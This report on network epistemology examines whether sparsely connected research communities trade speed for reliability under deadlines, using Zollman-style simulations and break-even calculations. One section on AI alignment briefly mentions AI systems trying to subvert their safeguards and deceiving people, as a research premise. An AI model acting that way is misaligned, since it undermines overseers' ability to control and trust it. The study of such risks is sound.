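# Speed and reliability in sparsely connected research communities working to a deadline

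## The question and the concepts it needs

Network epistemology is the study of how the pattern of communication within a group affects what its members come to believe. Economists, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists contribute to it, mostly with mathematical models and computer simulations, because nobody can change who communicates with whom in a large scientific community as an experiment. One of its best-known results comes from *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), in which the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated small communities of scientists choosing between two theories. Communities whose members saw fewer of one another's results settled on the better theory more often, but took longer. Philosophers now call the gain in reliability from sharing less the Zollman effect.

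The result describes a trade-off between reliability and speed. A community's reliability is the probability that it eventually settles on the better theory, and its speed is how few rounds of work it needs to settle. If the community can wait as long as it likes, only reliability matters. But if the answer will be useless after a certain date, a community that would eventually have found the truth may still be divided when the date comes, while a quicker and more error-prone one has already settled, probably on the right answer. Zollman's view was that whether speed or reliability matters more depends on the circumstances. The question here is what a community should do when time is short.

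### Networks, rounds and bandits

These models treat a community as a network of researchers, in which a link between two researchers means that each sees the other's results. A dense network has most of the possible links and a sparse one has few. Six researchers form fifteen pairs, so a complete network of six has fifteen links. A ring of six, where each researcher sees only the neighbor on either side, has six links, or 40 percent of the possible total.

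Time passes in rounds. In each round, researchers run experiments, share the results along their links and revise their beliefs. A round has no set length in days. It might be a week in one field and a three-year clinical trial in another, which matters when converting a calendar date into a number of rounds.

It also matters how evidence reaches people. Zollman's *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a later survey of the field, separates cases in which information simply arrives, as news does, from cases in which people must look for it. If the aim is only to spread a useful fact as fast as possible, the complete network is best. Research mostly involves looking, and the standard model for that is the bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts and can learn about a machine only by playing it. The gambler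 can exploit, which means playing the machine that looks best so far, or explore, which means playing a different one to learn about it. For a scientist, the machines are theories, methods or treatments.

*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) uses a small example to show what a researcher gives up by exploring. A safe option yields a known amount every round. A risky option yields 1 per round if it is good and nothing if it is bad, and a single try reveals which. Suppose the safe option yields 0.5 and the risky one has a 20 percent chance of being good. Trying the risky option then lowers this round's expected payoff by 0.3 (0.5 minus 0.2). It also gives a 20 percent chance of earning an extra 0.5 in every later round, an average gain of 0.1 per round, so it is worthwhile only if more than three further rounds follow. A myopic researcher, who does whatever looks best now, will never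 try the risky option, while a forward-looking researcher, who also considers what an experiment will teach, will try it if there is time to use the answer.

### How a community can lose the right answer

The scientists in Zollman's simulations are myopic, and he uses four imaginary medical researchers to show what can go wrong. A, B, C and D must each choose between a well-understood old treatment and a new one. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 respectively. Each works on whichever treatment looks better to them, so only C and D test the new one.

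Now suppose that the new treatment really is better, but that both trials come out slightly against it. Each such result has probability 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. Once all four have seen both results, their probabilities fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All four are below a half, so nobody tests the new treatment again. When a treatment is better, two independent trials will both come out against it 16 percent of the time.

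The researchers have reached lock-in, a state in which everyone has dropped the better option, so no new evidence about it arrives. The mistake persists because the researchers learn only from what they and their colleagues choose to work on, and work on the old treatment provides no evidence about the new one. If either condition were absent, later evidence could still correct it.

Sharing contributed to the failure. If D had not heard about C's trial, D would still have put the new treatment at about 0.56 and would have run a second trial, with a 60 percent chance of a favorable result. The community would have kept some variety in its members' work. Useful variety of this kind is usually called transient diversity, which *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* describes as parallel exploration of rival theories that lasts long enough for the community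 to identify the best one and converge on it. Convergence is essential to the definition, since a community that stays divided forever has not solved its problem either.

In his survey, Zollman warns that social mechanisms that preserve variety also slow consensus, and that whether the delay is worth it depends on the problem. Easy problems, where one option is far better than the other, hardly need variety, because individuals will probably get them right on their own. In the medical example, if the new treatment had been worse, D's persistence would only have delayed the correct verdict.

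### Three things called fragmentation

People who suggest fragmenting a research community may have quite different arrangements in mind. The four medical researchers can serve for all of them.

One possibility is to have fewer links, so that C and D never see each other's results. This rescues the new treatment because D doesn't learn of C's bad luck. The simulations represent this arrangement with sparse networks.

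Another arrangement is to pool results later. C and D work separately for two rounds and then share all their results with everyone, so no information is lost, but all of it arrives late. C gives up after one bad trial, D runs a second, and the pool now contains three results instead of two. If D's second trial goes well, D still puts the new treatment at about 0.56 after seeing C's result, and work on it continues.

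The remaining possibility is for groups to work on different approaches while everyone sees every result at once. The four agree in advance, or a funder pays them to agree, that D will keep testing the new treatment for ten rounds whatever the early trials show. After the two bad results, all four believe the old treatment is probably better, but D keeps producing evidence about the new one.

Having fewer links between researchers and pooling results later both restrict information, while dividing up the approaches restricts only what people work on. In this report, deliberate fragmentation means limiting the exchange of results on purpose, so it covers the first two arrangements but not the third. Real projects often mix them. The teams that produced the first image of a black hole with the Event Horizon Telescope worked in isolation, used different methods, and compared their images only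 afterward, combining later pooling with a division of approaches.

The distinction matters most when time is short, because a missing link holds back good news as well as bad. If D's trials had gone very well, A and B would have needed to hear about it in order to switch. A community that divides its approaches and shares everything avoids this delay, but someone has to persuade some of its members to spend rounds on work that everyone, perhaps including themselves, expects to fail. So showing that variety is valuable is not enough to show that researchers should share less. One also has to show that the community cannot get its variety in a way that has fewer drawbacks.

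### Three ways for time to run out

"Time is short" is ambiguous too. A fixed deadline is a known last round. Success in that round still counts in full, but any later success or further learning is worth nothing. The right plan then depends, sometimes strongly, on how many rounds remain, as *Modeling Human Decision-making in Generalized Gaussian Multi-armed Bandits* (2013) points out. In the example with the safe and risky options, a forward-looking researcher tries the risky one early but avoids it near the end.

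A deadline can also be too close for any plan to work well. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) considers a gambler who knows the number of rounds, spends a share of them testing two machines equally, and then stays with the one that did better. If the average payouts differ by Δ, the gambler cannot identify the better machine when the number of rounds is very small compared with 1/Δ². For treatments that succeed 50 and 60 percent of the time, 1/Δ² is 100 trials, and for 50 and 51 percent it is 10,000. Splitting 200 trials evenly will usually identify the better treatment in the first pair but is little better than guessing in the second.

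Discounting penalizes delay less severely than a deadline does. Later success still counts, but each round of delay reduces its value by the same proportion. For example, a cure that arrives a year late still helps patients, but they have gone without it for that year.

Finally, the end may come at any time. Suppose that in every round there is a constant chance h that time runs out. Then:

- The chance that time has not run out after t rounds is (1 − h)ᵗ.
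- So a success worth V in round t has an expected value of (1 − h)ᵗ × V, exactly what discounting by a factor of 1 − h per round would give.

Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, present this argument for learning machines, following a 1998 paper by Sozou. They interpret the discount factor that programmers usually give such machines as the probability of surviving another step. The two are equivalent when outcomes are averaged, though in any single history the success either comes in time or does not.

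It also requires h to be constant and known, so that the outlook is the same in every round the community reaches. With the payoffs used above, the risky option is then worth trying in any round if h is below 25 percent. But few people who face an uncertain deadline know h. If time has not run out after sixty rounds, h is probably lower than they feared. Tannira and Bettencourt show that averaging over possible values of h produces a discount rate that falls with delay. In the simplest case, where the possible rates are exponentially distributed with mean k, a success in round t is worth 1/(1 + kt) of its full value.

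The table compares these cases under a fixed deadline at round 20 and under a random deadline with a 5 percent chance of ending the work each round. When that chance is known, the random deadline also allows 20 rounds on average.

| Success comes in round | Fixed deadline at round 20 | Known 5% chance per round | Unknown chance, 5% on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 60% | 67% |
| 20 | 100% | 36% | 50% |
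| 60 | 0% | 5% | 25% |

A slow but reliable community that needs sixty rounds does badly under the fixed deadline, somewhat better if the end comes at random, and much better if nobody knows how likely the end is. Modelling a vague sense of urgency as a single constant rate therefore understates the case for patience. But if the danger is low now and rises steeply around some expected date, the situation is more like a fixed deadline, and patience helps only while that date is far off.

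### Why the question arises for AI alignment

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. The field has many rival approaches. The 2025 edition of an annual review by Arb Research organizes about 800 links into separate research agendas and gives many of them their own "theory of change", an account of how the work would help. Some agendas start from opposite assumptions. Researchers working on "control" look for ways to get useful labor safely out of systems that are already trying to subvert their safeguards. The most common approach is to adjust a model's outputs through further training, and the case for it assumes, among other things, that a model will find it hard to deceive people without practice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists open problems ranging from assessing the risk of losing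 control of AI to verifying that a system works as specified.

There is also no agreed method for choosing among the agendas. People in the field often call it pre-paradigmatic, a term that goes back to Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific paradigms. *Pre-paradigmatic*, by the research group Dovetail, explains this as the lack of any generally accepted set of concepts, theories and methods. Some researchers expect very capable AI within a few years, which would limit the number of rounds of research.

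The bandit problem fits this situation loosely. A gambler can count the money, whereas alignment researchers may disagree about whether an experiment succeeded, and two agendas may complement each other. Still, both dangers in the medical example have counterparts here. Researchers who all follow the same early results might abandon an approach that would have worked. If they split into groups that keep results to themselves, one group might find a workable approach and the others might hear of it too late.

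## Simulations of scientists choosing between two theories

Zollman's simulations place thousands of small communities in the same situation as the four medical researchers, with different beliefs, luck and networks. The calculations for the original four are simple enough to do by hand, and working through them makes the later results easier to understand.

### When the four researchers give up

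Beliefs are easiest to follow as odds. Researcher D starts with a probability of 0.66 that the new treatment is better, or odds of 0.66 to 0.34, which is 1.94 to 1. An unfavorable trial has probability 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence, such a trial multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. A favorable trial multiplies them by 1.5. Each researcher tests the new treatment as long as their own odds are above 1.

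One unfavorable trial takes D's odds to 1.29, and a second takes them to 0.86. So D stops once unfavorable trials outnumber favorable ones by two. C, who starts at 0.51, stops once the difference is one.

The 16 percent chance of losing the better treatment that Zollman gives is for the first round alone. If the first two trials come out differently, testing continues and bad luck can still strike later. Suppose that the four go on sharing everything and that each of them runs one trial per round. They all see the same trials and D is the most optimistic, so work on the new treatment ends when D stops. The chance that unfavorable trials ever lead by two is (0.4/0.6)², or 44 percent. (The same formula gives the chance of ruin for a gambler who wins 60 percent of even bets and can afford to lose two.)

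With every link removed, D still stops with probability 44 percent, and C stops with probability 67 percent. These outcomes are now independent, so the chance that both stop is 0.44 × 0.67, or 30 percent. The community does better only because two people now have to be unlucky separately. Isolation has not made anyone a better judge, since D alone is exactly as likely to give up as the whole community was before.

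A and B see no trials of the new treatment, so they will never take it up. The community needs enough links for news of a success to spread, but few enough that one run of unlucky results doesn't reach everyone.

### The model from economics

Zollman took his model from two economists, Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, who were interested in how people such as farmers learn about new technologies from those around them. Bala and Goyal (1996), in *Learning from Neighbors*, a working paper that came out as a journal article in 1998, consider a choice between an old method and a new one. The old method succeeds half the time. The new one succeeds with probability π, which is more than a half, if the world is in a good state, and with probability 1 − π if it is in a bad state. Nobody knows which state is the real one. A round then goes as follows:

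1. Each person has a belief μ, the probability that the new method is better, and uses the new method if μ is above a half.
2. Each person sees their own result and the results of their neighbors in the network.
3. Each person revises μ by Bayes' rule. A success with the new method multiplies the odds by π/(1 − π), and a failure divides them by the same amount.
4. Results from the old method change nobody's mind, because it succeeds half the time in either state.

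In the medical example, π is 0.6. The people in the model are myopic and ignore what their neighbors' choices reveal. If a neighbor drops the new method, a cleverer observer might infer that the neighbor has heard bad news elsewhere. Bala and Goyal left out such inferences to keep the mathematics manageable.

Bala and Goyal proved that if a chain of links joins every pair of people, everyone earns the same on average in the long run. One part of the community therefore can't prosper forever with the better method while another stays with the worse one. But in a finite community there is always some chance that everyone ends up with the worse method, because everybody could have a long streak of failures at the same time. So they asked what happens in an infinite population.

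They imagined an endless line of people, each of whom sees the results of the person on either side. Everyone starts out mildly optimistic and tries the new method in the first round. They then added a "royal family", five people whose results everyone sees. If π is 0.6, there is a 1 percent chance (0.4⁵) that all five royals fail in the first round. Everyone else sees those five failures and at most three successes, their own and their two neighbors'. So they see at least two more failures than successes, which is enough to bring anyone who started with a belief below 0.69 to under a half. The entire population then drops the better method for good, even though infinitely many people have just tried it and 60 percent of them succeeded.

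Without the royal family, the population is certain to end up with the better method. The proof uses people who are far enough apart to have no neighbors in common, so their results are independent. Each sufficiently optimistic person has at least some fixed chance λ of never seeing a run of failures bad enough to make them give up the better method. If there are N such people, the chance that all of them give up is at most (1 − λ)ᴺ, which approaches zero as N grows. One person who stays with the better method is enough, because everyone must earn the same in the long run. The same argument applied to C and D in isolation, but with two people instead of infinitely many. It doesn't limit how long the rest of the population will take to catch up.

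### The simulations

The royal family adds links and also gives a few people far more influence than the rest. To separate these two effects, Zollman compared three finite networks: the ring, the complete network and the wheel. Nobody has special influence in the first two. The wheel is a ring in which one member is linked to everybody and so acts as a royal family of one.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), who later replicated the simulations in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, report that in the original work the new method succeeded 50.1 percent of the time and the old one 50 percent, with each researcher running 1,000 trials per round. Because the difference is so small, about 46 percent of batches of 1,000 trials of the new method contain fewer than 500 successes and so count as evidence against it.

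Zollman gave the researchers random starting beliefs and ran each simulation until the community failed or succeeded. It failed if everyone was using the old method, since it was then locked in, and succeeded if every member gave the new method a probability above 0.9999 of being better. He ran each network 10,000 times at each size, and every run ended in failure or success.

The ring was the most reliable network, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. With ten researchers, the chance of success was about 0.97 in a ring and 0.89 in a complete network. The order was reversed for speed. The complete network did worse than the wheel even though all its researchers have equal influence, so unequal influence can't be what makes the royal family harmful.

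Zollman then tried every possible pattern of links among three to six researchers. Among the networks of six, density, the share of possible links that exist, predicted reliability better than any other common measure. Clustering, how often a researcher's neighbors are also linked to each other, improved the prediction slightly, and more clustering went with lower reliability. Inequality in the number of links made no difference. Four of the five most reliable networks had so few links that removing any one of them would have split the community in two. The five fastest had every possible link or lacked at most three.

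The networks of six scientists all succeed between 80 and 90 percent of the time, but their average times to success range from around 200 rounds to well over 1,000. Some small gains in reliability take hundreds of extra rounds.

Zollman averaged these times only over the runs that succeeded, so the quick failures of dense networks do not count toward their speed. We also can't tell from an average how many communities had succeeded by round 100 or round 300, which someone with a deadline would want to know. The standard for success, a belief of 0.9999, is also very strict. Reaching 0.99 takes only half as much evidence, and a community may have moved all its work to the better method long before either point.

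All these results are for cases where the new method is better. If the old one is better, density affects only how quickly a network gets the answer right. Every network does so eventually, because anyone who keeps testing the new method will find out that it is worse.

The overall benefit of sparsity therefore depends on how often new ideas are good. If half of new methods are better than the old ones, the figures for ten researchers imply that the ring is right 98.5 percent of the time and the complete network 94.5 percent, so the gap falls from eight points to four. If only one new method in ten is better, the gap is less than one point. The ring is slower in all these cases.

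### Why bad luck and good news both travel slowly

To see how the missing links mattered, Zollman compared 100 runs of the complete network of six researchers with the most reliable network of that size. After disappointing results from the new method, four times as many researchers changed their minds in the complete network. When only one researcher was still using the new method, that researcher was almost three times as likely to give it up in the next round if the network was complete.

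This is because the last supporter in a complete network has seen all the bad results that persuaded everyone else to give up the theory, and so is usually close to giving it up too. In a sparse network, the last supporter may have missed most of those results and still be fairly confident.

Calculating the failure rate of the complete network doesn't require a simulation. When everyone sees the same evidence, every researcher's odds change by the same factor, so the researcher who starts out most optimistic is always the last to quit. If that person begins with odds of k to 1, the community fails when the accumulated evidence favors the wrong answer by a factor of k. By Ville's inequality, the chance of this ever happening is at most 1/k, and it comes close to that limit when evidence arrives in small steps.

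When ten researchers start with random beliefs, the most optimistic is usually quite confident, and the average chance of failure is about one in nine. This matches the 11 percent of runs in which the complete network fails. For six researchers the chance is about one in five, which matches the lower end of Zollman's range. A community that shares all its evidence is therefore about as reliable as its most optimistic member. A ring does better because it can have several optimists with partly separate evidence.

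Similar arithmetic explains the difference in speed. An average batch of 1,000 trials multiplies the odds by 1.008, so moving from even odds to a belief of 0.9999 takes about 1,150 average batches. If everyone is testing the new method, a member of a complete network of ten sees ten batches per round and reaches that belief in about 115 rounds. A member of a ring sees three batches per round and needs about 380 rounds.

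The ring has a further disadvantage at the start, when some researchers are still using the old method. Researchers in the model see their neighbors' own results but not what those neighbors have heard from others. Someone whose neighbors all use the old method therefore gets no information about the new one until a neighbor switches and produces some results with it. Good news can spread around the ring only as one researcher after another switches. Real researchers do pass on what they hear, so a real community with few direct contacts is probably faster and less protected than the simulated ones.

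Sharing does harm in this model because researchers' beliefs determine what they test. In Assaad's simulations in *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree*, each member of a group of ten received one piece of evidence per round, whatever they believed. When the members interpreted evidence correctly, groups that shared it directly were more accurate than groups that didn't communicate. But sharing can also do harm in ways other than lock-in. In *Free information disrupts even Bayesian crowds*, Stein, Cruz and colleagues (2026) found that even perfect reasoners can be less accurate when they exchange more evidence, if they talk mostly to people who already agree with them.

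### Strong opinions in place of missing links

If the problem is that researchers give up too easily, another solution is for them to hold stronger opinions. Zollman tested this in 2010 with a second version of the model. He had in mind the bacterial theory of peptic ulcers, which most researchers abandoned after one large negative study.

In the new version, researchers don't know either method's success rate and can believe it to be anything from 0 to 1. A researcher's opinion of a method works like a tally of imaginary past trials, with α successes and β failures. The estimated success rate is α/(α + β). Real results add to the tally, so after s successes in n trials, the estimate is (α + s)/(α + β + n).

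The larger the tally a researcher starts with, the more stubborn they are. A researcher who starts with 2 imaginary successes and 2 failures, and then sees 480 successes in 1,000 real trials, lowers their estimate from 0.5 to 0.480. One who starts with 2,000 of each also begins at 0.5, but the same evidence lowers their estimate only to 0.496.

When Zollman drew α and β at random from between 0 and 4, so that a single batch of results could outweigh the starting opinion, the networks ranked in the same order as before. The Zollman effect therefore doesn't depend on there being only two possible states, or on one method's success rate being known in advance. He then raised the upper limit on α and β in communities of seven. The order stayed the same up to a limit of about 1,000. At around 3,000 the three networks were almost equally reliable, though slightly less so than the best network at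 either extreme. With still stronger starting opinions the order reversed, and the complete network was by far the most reliable.

The complete network improved, because its members no longer abandoned a method after a few bad rounds and had enough evidence to correct their mistakes eventually. The ring got worse, because its members were just as stubborn but saw much less evidence that might change their minds. Either few links or strong opinions could preserve variety for long enough to be useful, but a community with both often failed to agree.

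The ring's failures in this experiment differed from lock-in. Zollman stopped every simulation after 10,000 rounds of experiments and counted any community that was still divided as a failure, though some might have found the right answer with more time. He considered 10,000 rounds already extreme, which is reasonable, but the ranking depends partly on this cutoff.

### How far the effect extends

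Zollman wrote in 2007 that the order of the three networks stayed the same whatever the difference between the two methods. Rosenstock and colleagues checked this over a much wider range of conditions. They varied the new method's success rate from 0.501 to 0.7, the number of trials per researcher per round from 1 to 6,000, and the size of the community from 4 to 100. They ran each combination they tested at least 10,000 times and mostly compared rings with complete networks.

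For ten researchers running 1,000 trials each per round, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new method succeeded 51 percent of the time. At 52.5 percent and above it vanished. The arithmetic of a single batch of trials shows how quickly the problem becomes easy:

| New method's success rate | Effect of an average batch on the odds | Share of batches with fewer than 500 successes | Ring's advantage in reliability |
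|---|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | × 1.008 | 46% | 8 points |
| 51% | × 2.2 | 25% | under 2 points |
| 52.5% | × 150 | 5% | none |

In the last row, one researcher's results from one round will usually be enough to show which theory is better. Misleading results are rare, and in a complete network the other researchers' results will nearly always outweigh them.

The number of trials per round matters for a similar reason. Rosenstock and colleagues held the success rate at 51 percent and found that the ring's advantage grew as batches got smaller. With smaller batches, researchers reconsider more often and so have more opportunities to quit during a temporary run of bad luck, even though the community doesn't need more evidence in total. A researcher who looks at the results only after 10,000 trials won't see that the first 200 went badly, and so can't quit because of them.

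The ring's advantage in reliability grows until there are about ten researchers and then declines. With three researchers there is no difference, because a ring of three is also a complete network. The complete network becomes more reliable as it grows, both because its most optimistic member is likely to be more stubborn and because each round brings more data. With 100 researchers, Rosenstock and colleagues found that the complete network succeeded in 99.12 percent of runs and the ring in all of them. But the ring took about a hundred times as long, averaging 1,977 rounds compared with 20 for the complete network.

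The complete network was never more reliable than the ring in these simulations, so having fewer links would at worst make no difference to a community with unlimited time. But the ring was always slower, and under most of the conditions that Rosenstock and colleagues tried, it was not detectably more reliable.

The effect can reverse when researchers sometimes try the option that looks worse. Rosenstock and colleagues also examined a model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman in which each of eight researchers does this. When they did so 5 percent of the time, researchers in the ring earned more on average than those in the complete network. At 35 percent, those in the complete network earned more. Researchers who explore that much keep producing evidence about both options, so they need little protection from one another's unlucky results. The differences again shrank as the better option became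 easier to recognize.

Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that fewer links help only when learning is difficult because the options are nearly equal, the community is small or each round brings little data. They point out that this is an odd remedy, since researchers would be ignoring good data exactly when it is scarce. A community could instead require more evidence before dropping a theory, or rely on members who are stubborn or like to explore, and still let everyone see all the results.

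Zollman could reply that difficult problems are the ones that matter, since a community will probably get easy ones right however it is organized. Rosenstock and colleagues don't really disagree, and say that their findings sharpen the original result. But they doubt whether many real communities work under the conditions where the effect appears, and the models are too simplified to show whether they do.

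A problem can be difficult for reasons that have very different implications. In Zollman's simulations, it is difficult because the methods are almost equally good, so a community that locks in on the old method loses one success in every thousand attempts. Waiting hundreds of extra rounds to avoid that loss seems worthwhile only if the chosen method will remain in use for a very long time.

But a problem can also be difficult because evidence is scarce, and then a great deal may be at stake. In the Bala and Goyal version of the medical example, the new treatment works 60 percent of the time and the old one 50 percent. The four researchers still lose the better treatment 44 percent of the time if they share everything, because they see only a few trials before they have to choose again. A field with few researchers and slow, expensive experiments may be in this position. It would have the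 most to gain from protecting promising ideas against early bad luck, but it would also complete the fewest rounds before any given date.

In his later survey, Zollman calls a choice difficult if the options have similar payoffs or if their results vary a lot. He now presents sparse networks as one of several ways to maintain diversity, alongside strong initial opinions and individual habits of exploration. He notes that some of the social methods may also leave a community polarized. He thinks that whether more connections help or hinder a community in forming reliable beliefs depends on the learning problem and the community.

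## What a deadline does to the comparison

In Zollman's reliability figures, a community counts as equally successful whether it finds the better theory in round 20 or round 2,000. That makes sense only if the community can wait forever, so eventual reliability is the wrong measure under a deadline. Zollman recognized this in 2007 and recommended well-connected groups when speed is very important or when people's first guesses are probably close to the truth. He didn't work out how short the deadline would have to be for a well-connected group to do better, but a little algebra gives a rough answer.

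### Counting only the answers that come in time

Let q be a community's eventual reliability, the chance that it ever settles on the truth. When the last round T is known, communities should be compared by their chance of having settled on the truth by round T. For each community, this chance is q times the share of its eventual successes that come by then.

If time runs out with a constant chance h each round, a success in round t is worth (1 − h)ᵗ of its full value on average, as under discounting. For small h this is almost exactly exp(−ht), which is easier to handle. The community's score is then q times the average of exp(−ht) over its successful runs.

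Suppose for now that all the successful runs of a given network take equally long. The rate at which a sparse and a dense network do equally well follows in three steps:

1. Set the two scores equal: q_sparse × exp(−h × t_sparse) = q_dense × exp(−h × t_dense).
2. Collect the exponentials on one side: q_sparse / q_dense = exp(h × (t_sparse − t_dense)).
3. Take logarithms and solve for h, which gives the break-even rate h* = ln(q_sparse / q_dense) / (t_sparse − t_dense).

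The sparse network is better if h is below h*, and the dense one if h is above it.

Zollman's ring of ten researchers succeeded with probability 0.97 and his complete network with probability 0.89. He plotted the settling times without listing them, so this example uses illustrative times of 1,000 rounds for the ring and 200 for the complete network. Networks of six took from around 200 to well over 1,000 rounds. With these values, h* is 0.0861/800, or about 0.000108. The expected time left is 1/h, so the ring is the better choice only if the community can expect more than about 9,300 further rounds, which is over nine times the ring's assumed settling time.

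With a known deadline, by contrast, the ring is better whenever T is 1,000 or more, because it succeeds more often and all its successes arrive in time. The table shows the chance of a correct answer in time under both kinds of deadline.

| Rounds left (exact or average) | Ring, known deadline | Complete, known deadline | Ring, random end | Complete, random end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0% | 89% | 13% | 60% |
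| 1,000 | 97% | 89% | 36% | 73% |
| 5,000 | 97% | 89% | 79% | 86% |
| 9,300 | 97% | 89% | 87% | 87% |
| 50,000 | 97% | 89% | 95% | 89% |

The two cases differ so much because a random end often comes well before the average. If the average is 1,000 rounds, there is a 63 percent chance that time runs out before then. A community with a known deadline can safely use nearly all of its time, but when it might be stopped at any moment, each round of delay raises the chance that it will be stopped before it finishes.

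The formula uses only the difference between the settling times, so the result doesn't depend on how long a round is. With these reliabilities, the expected time left has to be about 11.6 times the extra delay. If having fewer links delays the answer by a year, the expected time left has to be almost twelve years.

Sparse networks compare less favorably in larger communities. In Zollman's simulations, complete networks settled faster as they grew, while rings and wheels became slower. The sparse networks' delay therefore grows with size, and beyond about ten researchers their gain in reliability shrinks. For 100 researchers, Rosenstock and colleagues found average times of 20 rounds for the complete network and 1,977 for the ring. If we treat these times as fixed, the break-even point is about 221,000 rounds.

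The break-even point also depends on how often new methods are better. The figure of 9,300 rounds applies if they always are. If only half are, the gap in reliability is half as large, and the break-even point rises to about 19,300 rounds with the same illustrative times.

The formula also counts only the delay from the extra rounds, not the resources needed to run them. Ten researchers running 1,000 trials each for another 800 rounds would run eight million more trials. In *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025) compared several ways of preventing a community from converging too early and found that gains in accuracy often require a lot of resources.

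### When a wrong answer does harm

So far a community that settles on the wrong theory scores zero, the same as one that is still undecided. This fits the medical example, because if the four researchers wrongly reject the new treatment, they keep using the old one, as they would have done anyway.

In other cases a mistaken consensus is worse than none. A team that builds the weaker of two untested bridge designs may be worse off than a team that is still arguing about them. If a wrong consensus is as bad as a right one is good, and takes equally long to reach, the score becomes (q − (1 − q)) × exp(−ht), so 2q − 1 replaces q in the formula. The ring's 0.97 becomes 0.94 and the complete network's 0.89 becomes 0.78. Then h* is ln(0.94/0.78)/800, or about 0.000233, and the break-even falls to about 4,300 rounds.

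The break-even point depends little on the assumption that mistakes take as long as successes. When a dense network fails, it often does so early, but even if every wrong consensus formed in the first round, the break-even point would still be about 4,300 rounds.

The severity of a mistake matters far more. If a wrong consensus is three times as bad as a right one is good, the break-even point is about 1,800 rounds. If it is more than about eight times as bad, the complete network does more harm than good on average, because it is wrong 11 percent of the time. The ring is then better however little time is left, provided that staying undecided does no harm. So urgency alone does not justify sharing everything. If the community has to act by the deadline and being undecided is itself a disaster, reaching an answer quickly is an advantage again.

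### Settling times vary

Real settling times vary from run to run, and this affects the two kinds of deadline differently. With a known deadline that leaves the complete network plenty of time, the ring is better only if at least 92 percent (0.89/0.97) of its eventual successes occur by the deadline. An average settling time of 1,000 rounds doesn't guarantee that. If the ring's times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 300 rounds, the deadline has to be about round 1,400 or later. If they follow an exponential distribution, in which many runs finish early and a few take very long, it has to be about round 2,500 or later.

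So the claim that the ring is better for any deadline of 1,000 rounds or more holds only if the ring always takes the same time to settle. Someone planning for a known date needs to know how long the slow runs take, not just the average.

With a random end, variation slightly favors the slower network. Finishing 500 rounds early raises a run's chance of beating the end by slightly more than finishing 500 rounds late lowers it, because that chance, exp(−ht), falls more and more slowly as t increases. But even if both networks have exponentially distributed finishing times, the break-even drops only from about 9,300 rounds to 8,700.

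Uncertainty about h has an equally small effect here. Earlier, averaging over possible rates gave a success in round t the value 1/(1 + kt), where k is the average rate. Using this in place of exp(−ht) raises the break-even rate only from 0.000108 to 0.000115. Uncertainty about the rate matters greatly when the delay is long compared with the time the community expects to have, but near this break-even point the delay is less than a tenth of that time.

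### Acting before everyone is certain

The definition of settling is a more serious problem. Few real communities wait, as Zollman's do, until every member's belief is above 0.9999. A hospital can adopt a treatment once most of its doctors favor it.

A lower standard of confidence reduces the ring's delay. If all ten researchers in Zollman's simulations are testing the new method, the ring needs about 270 more rounds than the complete network to go from even odds to 0.9999, but only about 64 more to reach 0.9. Some of these earlier decisions will be wrong, and the reliabilities of 0.97 and 0.89 don't apply to them.

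In this model, though, adopting a new method early is fairly safe because using it produces more evidence, which can still show the community that it was mistaken. Abandoning the method early is riskier because it can lead to lock-in. A community in a hurry therefore takes less risk by lowering its standard for adopting a new method than by lowering its standard for abandoning one.

*Ignorance in Social Networks*, a 2023 paper from the PolyGraphs project, shows how long it can take to convince the last few people. Its simulations had no deadline and stopped only when every belief was below 0.5 or every belief was above 0.99. With 64 researchers each running 64 trials per round and a new method that succeeded 50.1 percent of the time, the correct runs took an average of 419 rounds in a complete network and 109,127 in a ring.

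That is 260 times as long, although a member of the complete network sees only about 21 times as many results per round as a member of the ring. If everyone had tested the new method from the start, a ring member would have needed about 3,000 rounds on average to go from even odds to 0.99. Most of the remaining time is presumably spent waiting for pockets of skeptics to change their minds, since they see no trials of the new method until a neighbor adopts it. Most of the community might have held the correct view much earlier.

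Even so, the ring's extra reliability does not justify the delay under most deadlines. The calculation that gave the complete network of ten a failure rate of about one in nine gives a complete network of 64 a rate of about one in 63. Even if the ring never failed, the break-even deadline would be almost seven million rounds. A lower standard would change this conclusion only if it removed nearly all of the delay.

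In the paper, networks with almost the same number of links can also differ greatly in speed. A star, in which everyone is connected only to one central researcher, has 63 links, one fewer than the ring. It took 68,818 rounds, about 37 percent fewer than the ring. Networks that grew by attaching each newcomer to one existing member, usually a well-connected one, took 119,976 rounds, so a few well-connected people don't guarantee speed. A community that can maintain only a few links may save time by connecting everyone to one central member, but the paper doesn't compare the reliability of these networks.

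Mistrusting colleagues' results can slow a community down much as missing links do. In another set of runs, researchers in a complete network could see everyone's results but gave less weight to those from people whose beliefs differed from their own. The paper calls this discounting, which is unrelated to the discounting of later success. In the same setting with 64 researchers, it increased the average time from 419 rounds to 1,575. On an easier problem, where the new method succeeded 51 percent of the time, the average rose only from 5 rounds to 13. The comparison measured only speed, so it doesn't show whether mistrust also protected communities from lock-in.

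### Simulations that stop after a set number of rounds

Michalski, Serwata and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Network Epistemology*, used cut-offs and looked at outcomes besides full agreement. They ran the two-theory model on a network built from the phone calls and text messages of university students in the United States. A link between two students lapsed after about three days without contact. Over 110 days of one semester, the network averaged 148 active members and 157 links. The students' beliefs and experiments were simulated. For comparison, they also ran the model on several networks of 148 members whose links never changed, including a ring and a complete network.

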